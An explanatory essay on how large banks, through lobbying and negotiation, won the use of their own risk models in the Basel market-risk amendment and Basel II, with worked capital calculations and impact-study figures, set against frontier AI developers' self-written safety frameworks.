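# How large banks won the use of their own risk models under Basel II, and what it means for AI self-regulation

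## What is self-assessment of risk in banking and in frontier AI?

In self-assessment of risk, a regulated firm itself measures the risk that its regulator wants to limit. Large international banks have done this since the end of 1997, when supervisors began to accept the banks' own statistical models as a basis for part of their capital requirements. The companies that train the most capable AI models now do something similar. They test their models for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond to the results under policies they wrote themselves. The banking arrangement is about a quarter of a century older and has been through a financial crisis, so it is a natural place to look for evidence about the newer one. Understanding the comparison requires some knowledge of how bank capital works.

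### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with deposits and borrowing, which it must repay in full. The rest of its funding is capital, chiefly the money that shareholders have put in and the profits that the bank has kept. The Stanford economist Anat Admati (2015) explains that because the bank hasn't promised shareholders any particular payment, they bear the loss first when its assets lose value, and depositors and lenders still get their money back. Capital is a source of funds, and the bank lends it out along with the rest. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, therefore warn against thinking of it as money that banks "hold" or "set aside".

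Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital because a bank's failure hurts people who had no stake in it. The legal scholar Robert Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, identifies two such harms: taxpayers pay for rescues, and the wider economy suffers when trouble spreads through the financial system. A capital requirement provides a buffer against losses. It also works as a kind of tax on risk, since a bank needs more capital to take on riskier business.

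To apply that tax, someone has to decide how risky each asset is. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, set the first international rules for doing this in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually known as the 1988 Accord or Basel I. The Committee sorted assets into broad classes and gave each class one of only five risk weights (0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%), meant to reflect its riskiness. Under the Accord, a bank multiplies each asset by its weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must have capital equal to at least 8% of that sum. At least half of this required capital must be core capital (shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves). The rest can include weaker forms, such as long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts.

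Take an imaginary bank with £1,000 million of assets.

| Asset | Amount (£ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Company loans | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 650 |

Its capital requirement is 8% of £650 million, or £52 million. Suppose that it has exactly that much, and that £30 million of the company loans then turn out to be worthless. Capital drops to £22 million and risk-weighted assets to £620 million, so the capital ratio falls from 8% to about 3.5%. The bank can still pay everyone it owes, but it has broken the rule and must raise new capital or shrink. (The minimum has risen a good deal since. In 2026 the Bank of England put its benchmark for core capital across the banking system at around 13% of risk-weighted assets, against the 4% of 1988.)

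A bank can improve its capital ratio by finding more capital or by reporting fewer risk-weighted assets. If the weight on company loans fell from 100% to 50%, risk-weighted assets would drop to £400 million and the requirement to £32 million. The bank could then return £20 million to its shareholders or use it to support new lending, even though the loans would be as risky as before. Most of the dispute over internal models is about who sets numbers such as this weight.

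### Why shareholders want less of it

Suppose the same bank makes a profit of £6.5 million a year and all its capital is shareholders' money. Its return on £52 million of capital is 12.5%. If the bank replaces £20 million of that capital with borrowing at 3% interest, its profit falls to £5.9 million, but the return on the remaining £32 million rises to about 18%. The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, points out that even a tiny percentage cut in capital requirements can be worth billions of pounds to banks with very large balance sheets.

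It is much less clear that capital is costly once risk is taken into account. The higher return in the example comes with more risk, since a loss of £40 million would bankrupt the second version of the bank but not the first. *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) argues that shareholders in a better-capitalised bank carry less risk and should therefore accept a lower return, so it is a mistake to treat their required return as fixed and count the difference as a cost. It also argues that bankers who call equity expensive confuse the private cost with the cost to society. Some of the private cost is real, because tax systems commonly favour debt and lenders who expect a government rescue charge a bank less than its risk would justify. But the public pays for those savings. A bank's owners can therefore have good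 reason to want a lower requirement even where the public gains nothing from it, which is a reason for caution when the bank also supplies the risk measurements.

### The Basel Committee and its second accord

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of leading industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted international markets. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its only members are central banks and the public agencies that supervise banks. Thirteen countries had members on it when it agreed Basel II, its second accord, and the Committee now counts 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

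The Basel Committee decides by consensus, and its decisions "do not have legal force", according to its *Charter*. Members commit to writing the standards into their own countries' rules, and they may set stricter ones. Each country likewise chose how to implement the 1988 Accord. In the United States, four federal agencies completed their version in 1989, according to the archived page *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Nearly every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the Accord, including many that had no say in it. A standard without legal force can therefore determine what banks do almost everywhere, and a bank that dislikes one can argue against it both in Basel and at home.

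The 1988 weights were crude, as the Committee admitted when it wrote of "broad-brush judgements" at the time. A loan to a solid multinational carried the same 100% weight as a loan to a struggling start-up. The Committee proposed a replacement in 1999 and published Basel II in June 2004. Basel II kept the 8% minimum but changed how banks could calculate their risk-weighted assets. It has three pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital requirement. Under pillar 2, supervisors review whether each bank has enough capital for its particular risks. Under pillar 3, banks publish information about their risks and capital so that investors can judge them and punish the weak ones.

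### Three degrees of delegation

Bank regulators have handed over the measurement of risk to different extents, and it helps to keep the extents apart.

With **fixed weights**, the regulator sets the percentages, as in 1988, and the bank only sorts its assets into classes. Basel II kept a more detailed version, the standardised approach, for banks without approved systems of their own. It ties many weights to credit rating agencies' grades. For example, a loan to a government with a top rating gets a weight of 0%, and a loan to one rated below B– gets 150%.

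Under the **internal ratings-based (IRB) approach**, which Basel II introduced for credit risk (the risk that borrowers fail to repay), a bank puts its own estimates into a formula set by the regulator. The three main estimates are the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year; loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose; and exposure at default (EAD), which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point. A bank might put a company's PD at 1%, its LGD at 40% and its EAD at £1 million. In the "foundation" version, a bank estimates only the PD of its corporate borrowers and takes the other figures from the regulator; in the "advanced" version, it estimates all three. Both versions require the supervisor's prior approval. *The First Pillar*, the part of the Basel II text on minimum requirements, says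 the bank "must always use" the Committee's own functions to turn the estimates into a capital requirement. The Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls the bank's own measures "primary inputs" to the calculation.

Regulators delegate the most when they let a bank use a **full internal model**, which the Basel Committee first allowed for banks' trading in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). The bank's own model measures the risk of a whole portfolio of securities, currencies and commodities as value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The Committee set the probability at 1% and the period at ten trading days. With a VaR of £10 million, the bank therefore expects to lose more than £10 million over ten days only one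 time in a hundred.

Even then, the regulator kept some control over the result. The capital charge is the previous day's VaR or three times the average of the past sixty business days, whichever is higher, so an average VaR of £10 million normally means a charge of £30 million. Many banks objected to the tripling, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it, arguing that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that markets can change abruptly, and that no model handles exceptional events well. These are objections to relying on models at all, but the Committee allowed the models and added a margin.

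### What Basel II did not allow

Basel II did not extend the use of banks' own full models to credit risk, although many people believe it did. Lall's statement that large banks won "free rein to set their own capital requirements" goes too far for loans, which are the main business of most banks. In the complete text of Basel II, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), which has the same title as the 1988 Accord, the Basel Committee states that the framework "stops short" of letting the results of full credit risk models determine regulatory capital. Such a model estimates the losses on a bank's entire loan book, which requires assumptions about how far borrowers tend to default together. Under the IRB approach, the Committee built its own assumptions about this correlation into the formula, and the bank has no say in them.

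The Committee described the IRB approach as a point on a continuum between purely regulatory measures and full internal models. It could foresee moving further toward full models if banks could settle doubts about whether the models were reliable and whether their results were comparable across banks.

The correction matters for the comparison with AI because it shows that the most famous case of self-assessment in finance was only partial. But a bank could still get a lower capital requirement from the same formula by lowering its estimate of the probability of default, and a supervisor who saw only the final ratio couldn't tell a safer loan from a more optimistic estimate. For trading, Basel II kept the 1996 arrangement, which let banks use their own full risk models.

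### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) helped make the word "frontier" common in policy debate. Its authors came from universities and think tanks as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers models that *could* have such abilities because developers often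 cannot know whether a model has them before testing it, and testing may miss them.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it assesses severe risks of this kind and what it will do about them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Safety frameworks rest on the idea, which Anderljung and colleagues recommend, that the results of a risk assessment should determine whether a developer releases a model and with what restrictions. For instance, a framework might commit the developer to withhold any model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place.

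A purely voluntary framework leaves more to the developer than even the VaR models left to banks. A bank with a VaR model must still use the Committee's confidence level, ten-day holding period and multiplier, and must hold the amount of capital that results. A developer with a voluntary framework picks the tests, runs them, decides what counts as a dangerous result and chooses the safeguards that follow. Developers have no common unit for expressing the result and no equivalent of the 8% minimum capital ratio. Anderljung and colleagues considered industry self-regulation an important first step but doubted that it would be enough, and they wanted outside experts to examine the models and governments to enforce standards. Some laws now require developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but leave much of its content to them.

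In both banking and frontier AI, the firm measures the risk that the rules are meant to contain. The case for allowing this is much the same in both fields: the firm knows things that its regulator does not. Weber describes internal models as a credible attempt to close the gap between the risks that complex banks run and what supervisors can see from outside, though he also finds that the models exposed supervisors to capture by the banks. Whether banking tells us what to expect from AI depends largely on why supervisors agreed to the models. If the banks captured the rule-making, AI developers with similar resources and motives may well do the same. If supervisors lacked the expertise to measure the risks themselves, the remedy is to build that expertise before the rules become hard to change. Supervisors may also have judged, on the evidence they had, that the banks' own measurements would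 serve the public better than crude risk weights, in which case what matters most is how those measurements turned out.

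## How did large banks get their own models into the Basel rules?

Banks won the use of their own models in two rounds, for trading between 1993 and 1996 and for lending between 1997 and 2004. Lall gives the fullest account of both, first in the 2009 paper and then, with some changes, in the book chapter *Reforming Global Banking Standards* and the article *From failure to failure* (2011). Lall argues that personal connections brought the large banks to the regulators first, and that small banks and poorer countries arrived when the main decisions were already hard to undo. The Basel Committee's own papers confirm most, but not all, of this sequence. Blom (2011) interviewed regulators and bankers in *Banking on the public* and found that the regulators had more reasons of their own.

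### Trading risk, 1993–1996

The 1988 Accord covered only credit risk. In April 1993 the Committee proposed adding a capital charge for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Every bank would calculate the charge by the same standardised method, using features of its holdings such as maturity and credit rating. According to Blom, the proposal closely followed one that European supervisors had developed for the European Community, where banks had long traded securities alongside their lending.

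The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large American and European banks, complained that the standard method ignored the most "sophisticated" techniques already in use. In 1994 the Group of Thirty, a Washington body of senior bankers and officials, backed VaR models as far more rigorous than bankers' old rules of thumb. The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) summarizes the industry's objections. Banks argued that the standard method gave them no reason to improve their risk management and too little credit for diversification, and that it would make them measure the same risk twice, once for themselves and once for the supervisor.

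These arguments have some merit. If a bank holds shares and bonds whose prices tend to move in opposite directions, its total risk is less than the sum of the two separate risks, and a rule that adds them together requires the bank to hold too much capital. But correcting this also lowers the bank's capital requirement, so banks had reason to make the argument whether or not it was right.

The Committee tested the models before accepting them. In the second half of 1994 it made up a portfolio of about 350 positions and asked fifteen large banks to calculate its ten-day VaR at 99% confidence as of the same date. The raw answers were "quite disparate", partly because banks had read the portfolio differently or used cruder methods for options. After the Committee allowed for that, slightly more than half of the answers were reasonably close together, but considerable differences remained. Some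 banks had used a few months of data to estimate how much prices move, and others had used several years. Some had added up the currency, interest rate and share risks, while others had assumed that these partly offset one another.

Lall finds it surprising that the Committee endorsed models after a result like this. The Committee reasoned that the differences had identifiable causes, which it could limit by rule. In April 1995 it proposed to let banks use their own models, provided that they all used the ten-day period and the 99% level, drew on a minimum length of price history and followed set rules for adding up risks. This was a sensible answer to the disagreement among the banks, but it did less to show that the models were right, because the Committee had compared the banks' answers with one another and with its own idea of a reasonable figure, but not with actual losses.

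Lall also attaches importance to a social occasion in March 1995, where Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa of the Bank of Italy, then the Committee's chairman, and Charles Dallara, the IIF's managing director, agreed to start confidential talks between banks and supervisors. The talks may have influenced the final text, but the Committee had taken up the idea of using VaR models before they began. It had tested the models in 1994 and published its proposal only a month after the meeting. Lall's 2011 article says the Committee began to consider the models seriously only after the talks started, but Lall's own 2009 paper describes it as investigating them throughout 1994.

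When the Basel Committee published that text in January 1996, it wrote that the main feature of its 1995 proposal had been to respond to "the industry's request". By then the banks were asking for more, but they failed to remove the tripling of VaR or the floor under the charge for specific risk, which is the risk peculiar to one company's shares or bonds. A bank with a model still had to meet at least half of the standardised charge for specific risk, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this risk in bonds.

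The banks did win a valuable change in how they could combine risks. The 1995 proposal would have made them add up their VaR figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. The 1996 text let them assume that these risks partly cancel out, if their supervisor was satisfied with how they measured the correlations. For example, a bank might have a VaR of £10 million on interest rates and another £10 million on currencies. Adding these gives £20 million, which is tripled to give a charge of £60 million. If the bank's data show no correlation between the two, the usual formula gives a combined VaR of about £14 million and a charge of about £42 million.

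### Two reasons to reopen the credit rules

By 1997 both banks and supervisors were unhappy with the 1988 weights for loans. Large banks thought the weights made them hold too much capital against their safest lending. Supervisors saw that banks were getting around the weights, mainly through securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling claims on the bundle to investors. A bank could sell its better loans this way and keep the worse ones, since both required the same amount of capital. Blom cites a Federal Reserve researcher who found that by March 1998 the ten largest American banks had securitised non-mortgage loans equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans.

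Banks also used their risk models to exploit the 1988 rules. The models showed them where the rules overstated or understated risk, and one official told Blom that this gave them "a nice toolkit to also arbitrage the hell out of Basel I". Adopting the banks' own measurements was one way to close the gap between those measurements and the rules, so supervisors had their own reason to listen when the banks proposed it.

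The Group of Thirty recommended internal models in a 1997 report on global institutions and systemic risk. Officials resisted the solution it proposed but accepted much of its diagnosis. In November 1997, the Institute of International Finance (IIF) began pressing regulators to recognize banks' own measurements of credit risk. It argued that these measurements followed risk more closely than the Accord's arbitrary weights and that banks were already using them. An IIF working group published a detailed proposal in 1998.

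Officials responded coolly at first. Tom de Swaan, the Dutch central banker who then chaired the Committee, told a New York conference in February 1998 that banks' advances deserved careful study but that there were still "formidable obstacles" to putting them into capital rules. At the September 1998 conference where the Committee announced its review of the Accord, Bank of England economists described "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings, the grades that banks give their borrowers. They objected that the ratings lacked transparency. Two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were far less advanced than people had assumed.

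Meanwhile, William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, became the Committee's chairman in June 1998. At its first meeting under him, in July, the Committee decided to negotiate a new accord. Several insiders told Blom that the change of chairman mattered because the New York Fed was one of the main supporters of models. The banks now had an ally as chairman, and he led a powerful regulator with its own views.

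Lall puts more weight on McDonough's past. McDonough had spent 22 years at the First National Bank of Chicago and was, Lall writes, a close friend of Dallara. The two bodies also had older links. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Committee from 1977 to 1988, was one of the IIF's founders. These connections surely helped the IIF get a hearing, but they don't reliably indicate who favoured models. De Swaan, who had warned of obstacles, was chief financial officer of the Dutch bank ABN Amro by 2003. Patricia Jackson, one of the Bank of England economists who had described the hurdles, later chaired an IIF working group on ratings.

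The IIF's access to the Committee is better evidence of influence. In June 1999 it set up a Steering Committee on Regulatory Capital to make recommendations on the new accord. Lall writes that the steering committee was the Basel Committee's main discussion partner throughout the negotiations, and that its two working groups helped several Basel subcommittees draft parts of the text.

### From a few paragraphs to a full method, 1999–2001

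The banks wanted the Committee to accept both their full credit risk models and their internal ratings of individual borrowers. The Committee dealt with full models first and published discouraging findings in *Credit risk modelling* in April 1999. Banks had little data on past loan performance, and they might need many years of it, covering several credit cycles, to estimate the main quantities accurately. They also had trouble showing that a model worked, because a model that looks a year ahead produces only one result a year, while a bank can check a one-day trading forecast the next day.

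The Basel Committee's *Summary of responses received on the report 'Credit Risk Modelling'* (2000) repeated that such models might improve banks' own risk management and might eventually help supervisors. But the Committee did not think them ready for setting capital requirements, so internal ratings were the only part of the banks' request that remained.

They appeared two months later in the Basel Committee's *A new capital adequacy framework* (1999), the first draft of Basel II. For credit risk, the draft mostly proposed revised fixed weights tied to the grades of credit rating agencies. The Committee gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs, as a possibility for "some sophisticated banks". It also promised to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system.

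The Basel Committee committed itself to some version of internal ratings before the IIF's lobbying campaign of 2000, though well after the IIF's first push in 1997. Lall calls the approach "almost an afterthought" in mid-1999 and credits the 2000 campaign with making it a serious proposal. The approach did get little text in 1999, but Lall's description is misleading about the Committee's plans. In its press release, *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework*, the Committee announced that it would develop an approach based on internal ratings on the same timetable as the revised weights. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) added, in a summary for American banks, that the Committee would do so "in consultation with the industry". By January 2000, the Committee was describing the approach as "a key element" of the revision in *Range of Practice in Banks' Internal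 Ratings Systems* (2000). In mid-1999, however, it had not yet decided how much the banks would estimate for themselves or how many banks would qualify.

The banks wanted broad use of their own models. Adam Gilbert, a managing director at J.P. Morgan, said in American Banker's *Banks Say Basel Capital Plan Lumps Too Many Risk Categories Together* that regulators would ultimately need to "head toward a full internal models approach". Others supported internal ratings for different reasons. Standard & Poor's and Moody's, the main credit rating agencies, were hesitant about the official role the draft gave them, and Blom suspects they feared it would attract competitors. The European Commission also backed internal ratings but, according to GlobalCapital's *The EU on Capital Adequacy*, objected to reserving them for sophisticated international banks, since most lenders of any size already graded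 their loans in some way.

In February 2000 the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade association for derivatives dealers, published a joint report on the robustness of internal credit risk models. They also recommended the models to regulators as a means of "maximizing shareholder value". Sir John Bond, the IIF's chairman, publicly argued that internal ratings would make banks more competitive by bringing their capital requirements closer to their actual risks. An official at Britain's Financial Services Authority then said that more European regulators were "coming round to the view" that a large number of banks should qualify, and that the Committee might drop its promise to maintain the overall level of capital.

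Lall writes that by mid-2000 every member of the Committee agreed with the IIF's view, and that the Committee's working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF on the details. This may overstate some members' agreement, since Blom's interviews suggest that the Swiss supervisors did not believe in using models for regulation at all. They seem to have focused mostly on demanding higher capital requirements, rather than on opposing the use of models in principle.

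The Committee published its second draft in January 2001. The draft ran to more than 500 pages with supporting documents and set out foundation and advanced versions of the IRB approach. The Committee acknowledged that work with industry associations had been "essential" to developing the approach, and an IIF representative told Blom that the Committee's secretariat had asked the private sector for help with the proposals. The IIF's Steering Committee counted seven areas in which the Basel Committee had taken its advice.

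The Committee also now promised to maintain the existing level of capital only for banks on the standardised approach. For banks on the advanced approach, it limited the fall in requirements to 10% during the first two years. In June 1999 it had offered a more accurate calculation, and by January 2001 it was also offering lower capital requirements to banks that could do that calculation.

### Derivatives and securitised loans

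While the IIF worked on internal ratings, other associations focused on narrower parts of the text. ISDA's main target was the "w factor", an extra capital charge the Committee had proposed for risks remaining in transactions such as credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults). ISDA argued that the contracts were legally enforceable and that losses on them had been minimal. The Committee dropped the charge in September 2001, although some members had worried that certain derivatives concentrate risk instead of spreading it.

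ISDA also argued that banks needed less capital for credit risk in the trading book (the securities and derivatives they hold to trade), because they could sell these holdings quickly and revalued them at market prices. A former member of the Committee later told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book", and added that in good times it is hard to go against the banks. This is strong evidence because it comes from the side that gave way, but the interviewee was anonymous and speaking after the crisis. Lall's versions of the quotation also differ. In the earlier ones the speaker is talking about trading book instruments, and in the 2011 article about credit derivatives.

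The results of the securitisation campaign are easier to trace because they are numbers. Securitised loans are bundled together and divided into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order, the safest last. In 1999 the Committee proposed to weight tranches by their agency ratings, with the same weights for all banks. The European Securitisation Forum, which represented banks active in this market, protested in 2001 that the weights planned for IRB banks were "excessive" and should never exceed those for company loans with the same rating. The IIF supported it, and an American forum lobbied alongside it. The Committee almost halved the weights for IRB banks and then lowered them further over the next two years. The table shows the change for some ratings, and the capital a bank would need for a £100 million holding under an 8% requirement.

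| Rating of tranche | Weight proposed in 1999, all banks | Weight in 2004, IRB banks (senior positions) | Capital on £100 million, 1999 proposal | Capital on £100 million, 2004 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 7% | £1.6 million | £0.56 million |
| A | 50% | 12% | £4 million | £0.96 million |
| BBB+ | 100% | 35% | £8 million | £2.8 million |

Banks on the standardised approach kept the 20% weight for AAA tranches, so a small bank could need almost three times as much capital as a large one for the same security with the same rating. Both weights depend on the rating agency's assessment, so the usual argument for internal models, that a bank knows its own borrowers better than any regulator does, can't explain the difference. The forums argued instead that securitisation was an efficient way for banks to pass risk to those most willing to bear it, and the Committee repeated that point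 in its own papers.

In January 2004 the Committee also agreed to an internal ratings approach for banks' credit lines to off-balance-sheet vehicles funded by short-term debt. In March, a member of both forums' regulatory committees said that the Basel Committee had evidently "been listening".

### Small banks and outside supervisors

Small banks entered the debate in 2001, after the second draft. A vice president of an association of American community banks told Lall that small banks got involved late and that the Committee had by then "been convinced by the large banks". In the 2009 paper, this person describes the modelling approach as "already seen as the way to go", and in the later versions as "already set in stone". The milder wording fits the record better, since the Committee was still adjusting the approach two years later, though nobody was still debating whether to use it.

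The small banks complained that the accord would make it harder for them to compete. Midwest Bank, a regional American lender, wrote that the few banks able to use the advanced approach would need less capital against the same assets than the other 99% of the country's financial institutions. The association America's Community Bankers argued that the accord would benefit only the most complex international banks and burden the rest with an expensive set of rules. Japanese regional banks raised similar worries. Small American banks eventually got an exemption. In February 2003, US regulators announced that they would require only ten large banks to adopt Basel II and expected about ten more to volunteer, as Institutional Investor reported at the time. This spared small banks the cost of the new rules but didn't remove the advantage they feared their largest rivals would gain.

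Supervisors from countries outside the Committee objected in the same round. The Reserve Bank of India expected a "significant increase" in capital charges for banks in emerging markets, which would not qualify for internal ratings. The People's Bank of China commented that the proposals "basically address the needs of large and complex banks" in the Group of Ten. Non-member countries could raise such views in a liaison group, which Stephany Griffith-Jones and Avinash Persaud describe in *The Political Economy of Basle II* (2003). It had thirteen members (Blom counts sixteen), including Russia and China, and met every two months but had no power to decide anything. At a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, five large emerging economies complained about the effect on competition. According to Lall, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

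Anyone could in principle write to the Committee, and the Committee published the responses to its second and third drafts on its website. Blom sorted them by sender. Banks and other financial firms sent 70% of the 257 responses to the second draft, and private firms outside finance sent 3%. The proportions were similar for the third draft. The Committee did not publish the responses to the first draft, so the public record has a gap for the months when the IRB approach took shape.

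### The final bargaining, 2001–2004

Latecomers could sometimes still change the rules. Most small and medium-sized companies in Germany had no agency rating, and the government feared that the new rules would make their loans more expensive. In the autumn of 2001, with an election approaching, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder threatened to veto any European law based on Basel II. At a meeting in July 2002, the Committee eased the rules on loans to small companies and on credit card debt, which mattered to American banks. Associations of small companies had not written to the Committee by then. Germany had a seat on the Committee and a vote on the European law that would put the accord into effect, while India and China had neither. This weakens Lall's emphasis on timing, because a latecomer with a veto could still get the text changed.

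The large banks also failed to stop a new charge for operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud or system failures. Blom writes that the charge ended up very low and easy to avoid, but in the Committee's 2003 test it added about 11% to large banks' capital requirements. Deutsche Bank's chief credit officer, Hugo Banziger, said that year, "We will not accept Basel II in this form." Most large banks continued to support the project while negotiating its terms. Each expected to spend $50 million to $100 million on the necessary data and systems, and the senior risk officer of one American bank told Institutional Investor, "If we're going to implement Basel, we want to have lower capital."

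By 2003 earlier compromises were making it harder for the large banks, too, to win changes. J.P. Morgan Chase and others wanted a lower charge for loans that a third party had guaranteed, since the bank loses money only if the borrower and the guarantor both default. The Federal Reserve was sympathetic. A senior European regulator replied that he understood the point but that reopening it would "unpick the whole thing", much the same answer the emerging economies had received in Cape Town.

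The central bank governors of the Group of Ten approved Basel II in June 2004, with the IRB approach at its centre. Lall concludes that the final text included all of the large banks' recommendations. Roman Goldbach, who coded the proposals made during the negotiations, found that the Committee had adopted 17 from transnational banks and rejected 26. His count rules out the claim that the banks got everything they asked for, but it can't show that they lost overall, because it gives a technical footnote the same weight as the decision to accept internal ratings.

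## How much capital did banks stand to save?

Under the formula approved in 2004, a large bank could need half the capital that the 1988 Accord required for a sound company loan, but 50% more for a risky one. Its overall saving therefore depended on the loans it had made, its own estimates of their risk and the numbers the Committee had put into the formula.

### The formula for a company loan

The IRB formula gives the loss on a loan in a very bad year, less the loss the bank should expect in an average one. As the Basel Committee sets it out in its explanatory note, with the terms slightly rearranged, the capital requirement K (as a share of the amount owed) is:

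K = LGD × [N(x) − PD] × A

x = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average of a bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. In the underlying model, a company defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts, and asset values follow a bell curve. G(PD) is therefore the point on that curve below which the company defaults.

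R is the correlation, which measures how much the company's fortunes depend on the general state of the economy. The Committee set it between 24% for the safest companies and 12% for the riskiest, reasoning that weak companies more often fail for reasons specific to them. The rule is very close to R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), with a reduction for smaller companies. G(0.999) is the 99.9% confidence level, which corresponds to an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. N(x) is the company's probability of default in such a year. The Committee chose this high confidence level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

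Multiplying by LGD turns the probability of default into a loss. The formula subtracts the average loss, PD × LGD, because banks should cover it from interest and provisions. A raises the requirement for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. A equals [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the maturity in years and b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

For a £100 million loan to a large company, with an LGD of 45%, a maturity of two and a half years and a PD of 0.5%, the correlation is about 21%. The probability of default rises from 0.5% in an average year to 9.8% in the very bad year, when the bank would lose 45% of 9.8%, or £4.4 million. Subtracting the average loss of about £0.2 million leaves £4.2 million, and the maturity adjustment of 1.33 brings the capital requirement to £5.57 million. If the bank halves its PD estimate to 0.25%, the requirement falls to £3.96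 million. The corresponding risk weights match the 70% and 49% in Basel II's illustrative table. Under the 1988 Accord, the requirement was £8 million however likely the borrower was to default.

| PD | Probability of default in the very bad year | Risk weight | Capital on £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.4% | 49% | £3.96 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | £5.57 million |
| 1.3% | 15.8% | 101% | £8.08 million |
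| 5% | 28.4% | 150% | £11.99 million |

Halving the PD in this example cuts the requirement by 29%. Halving the LGD, which only banks on the advanced approach could estimate for company loans, would cut it by half, because the requirement is proportional to LGD.

### What the impact studies found

Regulators tested the new rules by having banks calculate their capital requirements under both accords. The third of these quantitative impact studies, QIS-3, covered more than 350 banks in 43 countries, according to the Basel Committee. American regulators ran QIS-4 on American banks in 2004 and published the results in the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006). The Basel Committee reported a further international study in *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006). The FDIC's *Estimating the Capital Impact of Basel II in the United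 States* (2003) instead worked from banks' past losses.

| Study | Banks | Change from the existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| QIS-3, American results (2002) | 20 large banks | −6% |
| FDIC estimate (2003, corrected 2004) | All insured American commercial banks | −24% with low LGDs, −9% with high LGDs |
| QIS-4 (2004) | 26 American institutions | −15.5% in total, −26% for the median institution |
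| QIS-5 (2005–06) | 82 large banks in the Committee's member countries | −6.8% on average |

The Basel Committee (2003) described the QIS-3 results as broadly consistent with its objectives. For the American banks, the modest overall change was the net result of large movements. Requirements for credit risk fell by 17%, and the new charge for operational risk added back 11 points, according to an FDIC staff memorandum (Zamorski, 2003). Requirements for home mortgages fell by 53%.

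The FDIC's researchers thought that QIS-3 understated how far required capital would eventually fall, because the banks had filled in the survey during a corporate recession and had assumed heavier losses than they normally suffered. For example, the banks expected to lose 0.5% of their mortgage balances in a year, when American banks had historically lost 0.15%. The researchers therefore took loss rates from 1984 to 2002, split them into plausible PDs and LGDs, and put those into the formula. The change in required capital ranged from a 39% cut to an 8% increase, depending on the LGDs and the state of the economy.

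These are corrected figures. The Global Treasurer's *Implementation Of Basel 2* (2004) reported the original finding as a fall of 30% or more. An outside economist then found a calculation error that made the capital requirements for company lending too low. The FDIC (2004) replaced the paper that August and said the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusions. Lall (2009) still cites the study for an average fall of 18–29%, with some banks above 40%, but those figures don't match the corrected version and may come from the original.

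QIS-4 alarmed the American regulators, who postponed Basel II and added safeguards. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies attributed part of the fall in required capital to good economic conditions, since banks' internal ratings of borrowers improve in a boom. They also found that only a handful of banks had used LGDs suited to a downturn, as the rules required, and that many had too few years of data. Other faults made the fall look smaller. Few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have lowered their requirements, and some chose cautious estimates where they lacked data. The agencies could not determine whether the errors on balance made the fall look too large or too small.

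Lall correctly reports QIS-4's 15.5% fall in total required capital across the banks studied, but compares it with a 31% fall in required core capital, which is the median among those banks. The comparable total for core capital is 22%. Lall also estimates that capital in the American banking system would have fallen by as much as $220 billion. That goes well beyond QIS-4, which covered 26 institutions and measured only the minimum capital they had to hold. Many banks hold more than the minimum.

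QIS-5 is the best guide to the gap between IRB banks and standardised banks, but its headline figures are easy to misread. Lall contrasts a 7.1–26.7% fall in capital requirements for banks on the advanced approach with a 1.7% rise for standardised banks. The 26.7% figure comes from just 12 smaller banks, and the 1.7% rise applies to large banks, almost none of which planned to use the standardised approach. Requirements for smaller standardised banks fell by 1.3%. The Basel Committee warned against such comparisons because different banks supplied the figures for each approach.

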